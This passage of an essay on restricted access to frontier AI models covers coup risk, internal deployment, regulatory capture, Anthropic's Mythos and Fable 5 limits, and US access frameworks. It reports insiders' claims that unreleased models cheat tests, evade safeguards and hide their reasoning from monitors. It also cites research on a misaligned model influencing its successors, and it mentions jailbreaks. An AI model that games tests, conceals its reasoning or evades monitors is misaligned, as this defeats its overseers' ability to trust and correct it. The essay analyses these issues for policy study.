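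The last of these bears most directly on restricted access. If only one group can use a system that disables military networks, the people who would normally resist a coup have nothing comparable to defend themselves with. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's proposed remedies include sharing powerful capabilities among several independent bodies, so that courts, legislatures or rival agencies can check each other. They also want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup and to be audited for hidden loyalties.

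Their argument is about future systems, and nothing in the 2026 record shows anyone attempting what they describe. A model that finds software flaws cannot by itself govern a country or persuade an army to obey. Giving Mythos to 200 organisations also spreads access far more widely than the argument assumes. The danger grows when the best model stays inside one company and outsiders do not know what it can do.

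### Models that outsiders never see

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines internal deployment, in which a company uses a model in its own work, especially in building better AI. This can begin long before the model is released. If the model speeds up research, the company gets a stronger model sooner, which speeds up research again. Rules that apply when a product reaches the market may not cover any of this. Stix and colleagues fear that a system with harmful aims might gain influence over its successors while few people are watching, or that a company might accumulate enough power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside notices.

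They recommend testing models before internal use as well as before release, setting rules on which staff and systems may use them, and telling selected government bodies what the models can do. The cryptography case supports their main premise, because for some time before December companies had models with an ability of great public importance and the public did not know. OpenAI and Anthropic did tell the government, however, which shows that internal models need not stay hidden from everyone.

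A week before the NSA's warning, Axios reported that many employees of the two companies doubted whether some internal models could ever be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). The report was based on more than two dozen sources. According to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, some sources thought the problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The unreleased models were reportedly far more capable than the public ones.

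Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two main worries. Rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to cheat and to evade their safeguards. The most advanced models also reportedly conceal their reasoning, or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. These claims come from unnamed insiders, and outsiders without access cannot test the models. An OpenAI spokesperson said new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's said the company might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

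The more dangerous a model is, the stronger the reason to restrict access to it, and the larger the advantage of those who keep it. A developer that judges a model too dangerous for any customer could stop using it as well. If it keeps the model for its own research instead, it prevents some misuse by outsiders but creates an unmonitored concentration of capability. According to Business Today, one option under consideration is limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications. This would spread some of the benefits, but the developer's staff would still have a far more capable model than everyone else.

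### Critics who need access

Outside testers could reduce this imbalance, but they depend on the developer for access to the model. Confidentiality terms can keep them quiet, as Glasswing's initially did, and so can the fear of losing access, even without such terms. Suppose ten laboratories test a restricted model and four find serious faults. If two of those four say nothing because they want to test the next model, the public sees eight reports, two of them critical. The apparent rate of serious faults falls from 40% to 25%, even though every published report is honest.

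A laboratory whose funding and publications depend on access to a model may withhold criticism, even if the developer sincerely welcomes it and has never punished anyone. The laboratory still has to guess how the developer will react, and caution is safer than guessing wrong. This harm is very hard to measure because there is no record of the reports that nobody wrote. The risk is greatest where a model has only one possible supplier, because a researcher who offends one of several suppliers can go to another.

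### Power that nobody misuses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a reason to object to such arrangements even if the holder behaves perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that freedom means the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to consider the other's interests. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he emphasized control, arguing that the holder of a power dominates people when they do not control how it is used. A slave with a kind master may never be beaten or given an unwelcome order, but is still unfree because the master could stop being kind at any time.

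Suppose a benevolent developer admits every deserving hospital, charges little, never shares a hospital's data and tells everyone about serious flaws as soon as it safely can. On Pettit's account, the hospitals are still dominated if the developer could cut them off tomorrow and they could do nothing about it, although they have lost nothing if freedom only means that nobody interferes. A sensible hospital director would praise the developer in public, avoid joining a lawsuit against it and hesitate to publish unflattering test results. Having to take these precautions is a harm of dependence, even though the developer has done nothing wrong.

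The test also shows the limits of the idea. Refusing to supply something is usually different from interfering, and a baker who turns a customer away does not dominate her if there is another bakery on the street. A developer's power over a hospital therefore depends on the hospital's alternatives. If an open-weight model a few months behind can do most of what the hospital needs, the hospital can risk offending the developer. It is much less free to do so if only the restricted model can find flaws that attackers are about to exploit.

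The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer objected to Pettit that freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a hospital whose supplier will almost certainly never cut it off is almost as free as one with a legal guarantee. Pettit answers that people could then make themselves freer by flattering the powerful, since flattery makes interference less likely. His reply is convincing for organisations that change their behaviour to keep access, but less so where the developer would treat them the same whatever they said.

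Supporters of restricted access have a more practical reply. Publishing the model would free the hospital from the power of one holder but expose it to many attackers it doesn't control either. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of abusing its position against the hospital in a given year. If 1,000 criminals get the model instead, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of breaking into the hospital that year, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, so the hospital is in much more danger. These attackers matter on Pettit's view too, because a criminal who can interfere at will and escape punishment also dominates the victim.

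The comparison is less one-sided if the harms differ in scale. A criminal gang may shut down one hospital, while a developer that abused its position could harm every organisation that relied on it. A small chance of such abuse could outweigh a large chance of a local attack. But someone who fears both would look for a way to limit the developer's power without arming the criminals, rather than choose between the two risks on probabilities alone.

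Pettit considered a similar choice in *Republicanism* between two strategies against domination. One is reciprocal power, in which people have enough resources to defend themselves against each other. The other is constitutional provision, in which an authority that is itself under control stops people from interfering arbitrarily. He preferred the second, partly because people who defend themselves by threatening others end up interfering in one another's lives. Publishing a model's weights resembles reciprocal power and works only for those who can use the model to defend themselves, which many hospitals cannot. A hospital that could challenge a refusal before an independent body with power to overturn it would be less dominated, even if the model stayed restricted. But if that body answered to nobody, the hospital would be subject to its unchecked power instead.

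## When does a safety reason serve private advantage?

Critics of restricted access often say that developers use safety as a cover for profit. They may mean that the developer is insincere and does not believe its own safety reason. They may mean that the developer is biased, because its commercial interest made the reason easier to believe. Or they may mean that the restriction entrenches the developer by strengthening it against its rivals and customers, whatever it believes.

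To prove insincerity, a critic needs evidence of what executives thought, such as internal messages. A critic can detect bias only from a pattern across many decisions. Entrenchment is easier to check because it depends on the terms of a restriction and their effects.

A rule can entrench a company even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a government that wants only to protect the public requires all developers of capable models to vet their users, which costs each of them $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual sales would spend 0.1% of its revenue on vetting, while a new rival with $20 million in sales would spend half. The rule may still be worth having, but it shields the large company from competition.

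A developer's choice of safety restrictions can be biased toward profit even if nobody lies. If its safety staff propose ten restrictions, five profitable and five costly, managers may well scrutinize the costly ones more closely. They might then adopt four of the profitable restrictions and only one of the costly ones. Outsiders would see that most of the company's restrictions are profitable, even though there is a sincere reason for each.

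*Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, from the business newsletter Stratechery, accepts that Anthropic believes its safety reasons, but finds it too convenient that the resulting policies are so good for business. For example, Anthropic cited safety when it began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers it had promised zero retention. It said it would not train models on the data, but did not guarantee this, which it could have done by storing the data with a third party.

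Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping limits that hurt its business. In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) points out that the company had weakened its own policy on when a model is too dangerous to deploy, and he expects its planned stock market listing to put more pressure on costly commitments. But Anthropic also refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. A company that invoked principles only when they were profitable would probably have given way. Gantt agrees with both limits but argues that Congress should have set them.

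### Rules that suit the firms they cover

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually seek the regulation they get and that it mainly benefits them. One benefit is control over who may enter the market. When a rule keeps competitors out, a few firms each gain a lot while each customer loses only a little, so the firms lobby harder.

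Stigler's examples included the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Heavy trucks damaged roads, so states had a genuine public reason to limit their weight, but the trucks also took business from railways. Stigler found that the quality of a state's roads helped explain its limit. So did the number of trucks on its farms and how far its railways typically carried goods, which mattered because trucks competed with railways mainly over short distances.

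In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle described how public and private reasons for a law combine. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. The Baptists supplied the public argument, and the two groups did not need to cooperate or even speak.

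Yandle's story fits AI imperfectly, because the same developer can sincerely support a restriction, like the Baptists, and profit from it, like the bootleggers. Although the bootleggers' profits show who benefited from the law, critics can't use them to judge whether drinking on Sundays did any harm.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how capture might happen in American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials pay attention to, and 13 described advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, and nine mentioned the management of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasises some goals at the expense of others. Only the last concern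 resembles the complaint about restricted models. Because the study relies on the beliefs of 17 people, it cannot show how often capture happens.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that regulatory capture can happen without corruption. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know much more than their regulators. Officials who want to understand a restricted model may have to ask its developer, which can answer honestly and still omit risks or remedies it has never had a reason to consider.

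However, companies do not always support regulation to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of self-serving fear-mongering. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company backed SB 53, a California AI safety law, only after legislators exempted all but the biggest developers, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic promises Trump admin its AI is not woke*. Because the law binds Anthropic and spares its smaller rivals, it is a poor example of Stigler's barriers to entry.

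Arguments for openness can also serve large firms. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2024) found that open models allow some outside scrutiny and let people build on existing work. But they do not by themselves reduce the concentration of power, because a few large companies still control much of what else people need to build and use AI, including data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. A start-up that downloads a free model may still rent its computers from Microsoft or Amazon. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter in favour of open models, but it did not oblige them to publish anything. Both continued to depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observed.

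### Six tests of a restriction

A developer that restricts access to its own model writes the rule itself, so it doesn't need to capture a regulator. Outsiders can still look for features that turn a precaution into a commercial barrier.

1. Does the restriction bind the developer and its partners? If they can use the ability freely, they gain whatever everyone else loses.
2. Can rivals qualify? A competitor that handles the model as safely as a partner poses no greater risk of misuse.
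3. Does it cover only the dangerous ability? Withholding harmless abilities adds to the developer's advantage without making anyone safer.
4. Does it end when equivalents are public? By then it no longer keeps the ability from attackers.
5. Does it cost the developer money? A company is less likely to invent a reason for losing sales.
6. May an outsider review it? Otherwise the developer is the only judge of the other five answers.

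Most of these tests detect entrenchment. The test of cost also helps to assess sincerity. Suppose half of all developers are sincere and half care only about profit. Both kinds will adopt a profitable restriction, so adopting one is not evidence for or against sincerity, and the probability that the developer is sincere stays at 50%. If 80% of the sincere developers and 10% of the others would adopt a costly restriction, then 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%, of those that adopt it are sincere.

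### Why did Anthropic restrict Mythos Preview?

Sceptics offered two commercial explanations for the limited release of April 2026. One was publicity. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, compared the release to announcing a bomb and then selling shelters to chosen customers, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. OpenAI was itself restricting a cyber model to vetted defenders that month, though it admitted thousands of them. The security specialist Bruce Schneier, who had less to gain, called the launch "very much a PR play", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. But Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, and Schneier thought the people panicking about the implications were right.

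AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives the best independent evidence on the danger. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Before April 2025, no model had solved any exercises at that level. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

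The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended organisation. The test does show that the model could attack small, poorly defended ones once it had access to their networks, which is enough to make caution reasonable.

The evidence that Mythos was unique is weaker. The Next Web reported that Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, had shown that eight much smaller models could detect a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. Anthropic said, however, that Mythos had also exploited the flaw without human help. In May, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts, equalling Mythos Preview's first result. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded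 in six of ten, and also completed a second simulation that the earlier version had failed to complete. Ten attempts are too few to rank the models precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The other commercial explanation was a shortage of computing power. Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that this suspicion had grown as Anthropic's services became less reliable, although the company said its only motive was safety. An unnamed White House official told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic lacked the computing power to admit more organisations without degrading the government's access. According to The Next Web, Anthropic was then considering investment offers that valued it at more than $900 billion, partly to pay for more infrastructure.

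A shortage of computing power may well have contributed to the limits in April and May, but it cannot explain those that remained after 9 June. Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone that day but still reserved the cyber abilities for selected partners. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so they should need about the same computing power to answer a request. A company short of computing power would limit how much people use a model, but would have little reason to restrict what they use it for.

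The charge that Anthropic was insincere about Mythos is therefore weak. The company had a real danger to worry about, and it also got publicity and perhaps less load on its computers.

### What Fable 5 held back without telling users

The evidence of private advantage is stronger for one of Fable 5's safeguards. Fable notified users whenever it passed a request about cybersecurity or biology to Opus 4.8. For another kind of request, Fable itself gave a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this safeguard in the 319-page system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards.

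The original wording, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), applied the hidden limits to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic gave three examples: the systems that prepare a model's initial training, the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. In the same passage, it contrasted these limits with its safeguards for distillation, which users could see. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) had also reported on launch day that Fable handed distillation requests to Opus 4.8. The Stimson Center was therefore mistaken when it wrote that the hidden limits concerned distillation.

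In a later statement, Anthropic promised to make the "safeguards for frontier LLM development" visible, and its *System Card* (2026) for the two models, as revised on 11 June, lists distillation and frontier AI development as separate triggers. The difference matters because a limit on distillation stops people from copying Claude's answers, whereas the limit on frontier AI development also affected a chip designer who had no intention of copying anything.

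Anthropic could weaken an answer by altering the user's request before the model processed it, adjusting the model's internal calculations to push the answer in a chosen direction, or making small changes to the model's trained parameters. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Even so, a researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether their idea was bad, the model had made a mistake, or Anthropic had interfered.

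Researchers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, wrote that the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety had been "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead an Anthropic project to build an AI scientist, feared that the limits would hinder work on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. The limits probably did not affect most such work, which rarely involves training the largest language models, but a medical researcher affected by mistake would not have known.

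In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, found the visible limits on cybersecurity and biology frustrating but consistent. He saw the hidden limit on AI research as a way to entrench Anthropic's lead, and asked why, if safety was the reason, Anthropic had not built a visible safeguard there too.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the statement in which Anthropic announced its reversal and explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust, because people can reword a request until it gets through, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and ready sooner, with very few mistaken blocks. It said that hiding the safeguard had been the wrong trade-off and apologised. From that week, Fable openly passed flagged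 requests to Opus 4.8.

The explanation is plausible, since a hidden limit is harder to probe. But it justifies speed and concealment, not the decision to limit AI development. Anthropic's system card justified that decision by a concern about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Anthropic was uncertain how severe the risk was.

The evidence for this risk was much weaker than the evidence on hacking. In the same system card, Anthropic judged Mythos 5 well below its human engineers in AI research and saw no sign that AI had doubled the pace of its own progress for a sustained period. These findings are compatible with the risk, since a model can help a rival without replacing its engineers. But AISI had measured what Mythos Preview could do in a cyberattack, and Anthropic offered no similar measurement of how much Fable could speed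 up a careless rival's work on a dangerous model.

The restriction also fitted its stated purpose badly. If Anthropic was worried about developers with poor safeguards, it could have exempted those with good ones. Stratechery concluded that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build the most advanced models. The system card doesn't go that far, but a limit that applies to careful and careless rivals alike has much the same effect. In the revised card, Anthropic discussed the first version under the heading "competitive use safeguards", though the heading alone proves little, because the company's terms already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models.

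The table applies the six tests to both cases.

| Test | Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | Fable 5's limits on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the developer and its partners? | Partners had to keep to defensive work; Anthropic could use the model itself | Not Anthropic, which used the underlying model in its own research |
| Can rivals qualify? | Google had access, but companies could not apply | Anthropic announced no programme for rival developers |
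| Does it cover only the dangerous ability? | No, Anthropic withheld the whole model | It covered a narrow set of tasks, but ignored how careful the developer was |
| Does it end when equivalents are public? | Anthropic released Fable 5 almost seven weeks after GPT-5.5, but kept the cyber limits | Anthropic published no end date or condition |
| Does it cost the developer money? | Unclear: lost sales and $100 million in usage credits, set against publicity | Probably very little, at 0.03% of traffic |
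| May an outsider review it? | AISI tested the ability, but no outsider could overturn an access decision | No, and at first users could not even detect the limits |

Mythos Preview's mixed results are partly excusable because a developer cannot withhold a single ability until it has a filter that reliably recognises requests for it. Anthropic also released the rest of the model once it was confident in its new safeguards. The limits on AI development do worse on almost every test. Anthropic later stopped covertly weakening answers and openly handed requests to Opus 4.8 instead, but careful rivals still had no way to qualify and the limits still had no published end date. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

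### Profitable caution

The best defence of developers is that a safety reason can be true even when it is profitable. Suppose a drug company withdraws an old medicine, saying it damages the heart, just as its expensive replacement goes on sale. The company profits from the withdrawal, but we need medical evidence to know whether the old medicine is dangerous. Likewise, AISI's results are no less alarming because Anthropic benefited from the attention.

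A rule against every precaution that profits the developer would also do harm. Say a developer could earn $100 million by releasing a dangerous model to everyone, or $120 million by selling it only to vetted defenders. If the rule barred the restricted sale because it earns more, the developer would have to release the model widely or give up the income from it. Few companies would give up the income, so the rule would discourage caution that the public needs.

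This defence can even cover part of what Anthropic did with Fable 5. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help others build competing models, even if its motives were partly commercial, and that its serious mistake was to hide the refusal. Companies do not normally have to help their competitors, but a company that refuses for commercial reasons should say so, because when it gives a safety reason it is asking the public to accept a loss for the public's own protection.

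Safety is also a weaker defence of a restriction's terms than of the restriction itself. A developer can let qualified rivals apply, set a date for reconsidering the limits, or store customers' data with a third party, all without giving attackers the model. If it refuses such changes, it needs a safety reason for each refusal beyond the danger of the model.

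## What changes when the government chooses the users?

A developer profits from some of the restrictions it imposes, which is a reason to let somebody else decide who may use a dangerous model. In the summer of 2026, the US government took over part of that decision. Its officials do not sell AI models, and they work for an elected president. But they acted mostly through private requests and under rules they kept from the public.

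| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | White House officials resist wider access to Mythos Preview | None published |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which plans a voluntary government preview of new models | The president's general powers; the order names no statute on access to AI |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export-control law |
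| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5 | A partial relaxation of the export controls |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to vetted partners | A government request, with no public order |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both Anthropic models | The same export-control law |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public | None needed |
| By 1 August | Officials complete the framework for reviewing models | Executive Order 14409 |

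### From persuasion to an executive order

In the spring, White House officials resisted Anthropic's plans to give more organisations access to Mythos Preview, and one official cited the effect on the government's own access. So the government was judging a matter of public safety while also being a customer whose service would get worse if Anthropic admitted others.

Trump was expected to sign an order on advanced AI in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after it had already invited technology executives, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The text he signed on 2 June was nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). One difference was how long the government could have a model to itself. The May draft allowed up to 90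 days, some in the industry had wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

The order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with three stages:

1. The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", using a classified test of its cyber abilities.
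2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner receives the model.
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners who get early access.

The 30-day limit applies only to the second stage. The order does not limit how long trusted partners may have a model before everyone else gets it.

Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that this part of it does not authorize compulsory licensing. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a hospital left off the list of trusted partners could not sue under it.

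However, the order does direct the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help small defenders, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of them would have met Anthropic's standard for Glasswing. A government has a reason to help such organisations even when they are poor customers and each protects few people.

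### Ninety minutes to comply

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by an advocacy group that is suing for records of the government's AI policy. Anthropic cut off every customer because the ban was difficult to apply.

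RUSI reported that the letter cited concern over "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The phrase resembles wording in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department restrict such technologies. Export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which explains why the ban extended to Anthropic's staff. But users of a hosted model receive its answers, not the model itself, so it is debatable whether Anthropic was exporting the technology. According to Protect Democracy's filing, the government had never before used this power to control access to a model.

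Officials were also worried about a possible jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around a model's safeguards, and they disagreed with Anthropic about it. An effective jailbreak would have been serious because only its safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5.

Restricting access by nationality is a crude way to deal with a jailbreak, though. American criminals can use one as easily as foreign criminals can, and the ban also excludes defenders, such as a foreign engineer who maintains the hospital's software. The ban would make more sense as a precaution against spying by foreign states, but those states could still use Americans' accounts.

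Two weeks after issuing the order, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models four days later. According to Protect Democracy, officials never published the names of the trusted organisations or the criteria for choosing them.

The directive did not breach the promise about licensing in Trump's order, because that promise limits only one section of the order and leaves other powers intact. But the directive changed what "voluntary" meant in practice, because a developer asked for a preview now had to consider what might happen if it refused. RUSI called the directive a reminder that the government can command what companies offer voluntarily.

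### Customer by customer

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launching it. On 26 June it announced that only a small group of vetted partners would get the model at first, as the government had requested. OpenAI had shared the partners' details with the authorities, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, but it did not name the partners publicly.

The Information described a larger role for the government. It reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that officials would approve access one customer at a time, which would let them refuse a customer. OpenAI's public account was also consistent with the government only receiving a list. Because no order had been published, outsiders could not tell which arrangement applied.

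The administration argued that it needed to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before wide release. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and wanted to be sure that the safeguards were adequate. That aim is reasonable, because a jailbreak is easier to fix before millions of people can try it, and the government has to worry about attacks on systems that OpenAI knows nothing about. It is less clear why officials needed to approve each customer to test the safeguards.

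Altman accepted extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI called the limits a short-term step and warned that they kept useful tools from developers, businesses, security professionals and foreign partners. OpenAI was already picking customers for its own restricted cyber models, so Altman had a commercial interest in objecting, and he was defending the company's freedom to choose its customers more than the customers' right to a fair decision.

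Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called the emerging system an improvised licensing regime. The analyst Samuel Hammond compared it with CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. But CFIUS works under a statute that sets deadlines for its reviews, while GPT-5.6's customers had no published conditions to meet and officials had no deadline for answering them.

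Mowshowitz quoted both The Information's report and Hammond's remark in *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. He was glad the government had started to act on dangerous models, but strongly objected to opaque, politicised decisions about who could use them. He wanted a predictable, formal procedure. He thought the first few weeks of delay would do little harm, because developers need that time for other preparations anyway, but that delays of many months would be dangerous.

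The danger of delaying public access depends on the size of the lead over rivals. Mowshowitz put American models about nine months ahead of Chinese ones, so a two-month delay would leave seven. AISI estimated that open models were 4 to 7 months behind in cyber abilities. On that estimate, a two-month delay would use up 29% to 50% of the lead before the public could use the better model.

Mowshowitz also quoted Andrew Curran, a commentator on AI, who pointed out that the policy slowed releases but not training. Developers would therefore have their newest models to themselves for longer. The policy could thus increase the concentration that makes restricted access worrying. The effect was small in this case because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public 13 days after the limited launch.

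### A framework that only some companies have read

The government stayed involved after that release. On 14 July the White House announced GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which agencies and AI companies coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Three days later CNBC reported that officials were deciding who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on two unnamed sources. They said the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent, now needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disagreed.

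The GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some legal liability when they share information about threats. Protecting a company that reports a flaw is quite different from deciding which companies may have a model, so the Act does not settle whether the government can make that decision. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions.

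Officials completed the framework by 1 August, the deadline in Trump's order. Constantin noted in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The tests and thresholds are classified, but the framework is not. An unnamed official told Axios, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Public knowledge of the framework's contents comes from Axios' sources, whose account Protect Democracy's filing summarises. The framework reportedly covers closed models whose advanced abilities could threaten national security, without clearly defining "closed" or "advanced". Officials from several parts of the government review the model for 30 days in a highly secure environment that records everyone who uses it. During that time, the developer restricts its own employees' access. If this works as described, it would limit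 the developer's private head start, which the earlier restrictions on customers did not affect.

The framework, as reported, exempts open models from review. Unlike a closed model, an open model cannot be withdrawn after its weights are public, which is a reason to review it before release. The government may have exempted open models because it judged that it could not control them after that point. The exemption also limits how long a review can delay attackers' access to a dangerous ability, because they could get the same ability from an open model that was never reviewed.

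On 7 August, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participating companies and the framework's legal authority. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy had received no records by 1 September, when it sued. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, and nobody had reported its publication by early December.

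### Why would secrecy help the largest developers?

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security, but wanted the rest published, including the standards, the requirements, and how the process is structured and operates.

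The coalition argued that a White House AI framework known only to the largest companies could influence the market, enable regulatory capture and entrench those companies' models. Few people had seen the framework, and officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from the discussions, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

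Suppose the framework requires a secure facility that takes 60 days to build. A developer that has read the framework can build the facility while it trains its model, so only the 30-day review delays its release. A rival that learns of the requirement when its model is finished is delayed 90 days. Even if the reviewers treat both companies identically, the first can release its product two months earlier.

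The argument is stronger for small developers of closed models than for open-source developers. If Axios' sources are right, open models are not subject to the review, so their developers don't need to build a facility. But they still have to plan around a rule that they cannot read and that officials could change without telling them. Investors may be reluctant to fund a large training run under such a rule.

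*White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, an August statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, compared AI oversight with bank regulation, where outside auditors need to know what counts as a violation. The comparison supports publishing duties and procedures but does not require publishing the exact test questions. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker might learn which abilities worry the government most. The letter had already made this concession, but the White House withheld the unclassified rules along with the classified tests.

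### Developer choice and executive choice

The government's record in 2026 makes it possible to compare its choices with those of developers.

| | Developer chooses | Executive chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | A company's ordinary freedom to choose customers | An elected president, but no statute on who may use a model |
| Expertise | Knows its own model best | Knows more about attackers and can compare rivals' models |
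| Likely favouritism | Business partners | Allies, or companies that comply |
| Review by courts | Mainly contract and competition law | Constitutional and information law, but informal requests are hard to challenge |
| Foreign users | Valuable customers | People to whom officials do not answer |

An elected government has a better claim than a developer to decide what risks the public should bear. Voters can also react to how it decides, while the people a developer turns away have no comparable way to hold it to account. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Lawmakers in the new majority have promised to investigate ties between the White House and the industry.

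An election gives a president only the powers that the law provides, and voters cannot judge decisions they never hear about. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which publishes the EU AI Office's powers to request information and evaluate models. The comparison is inexact because examining a model is different from choosing its customers, but the Act does show that a government can demand access to a powerful model under published rules.

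The government's expertise is uneven. The NSA knows what foreign attackers are trying to do, and it can see unreleased models from companies that would never show them to each other. The civilian centre that tests AI models is much weaker. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had also stopped publishing its test results.

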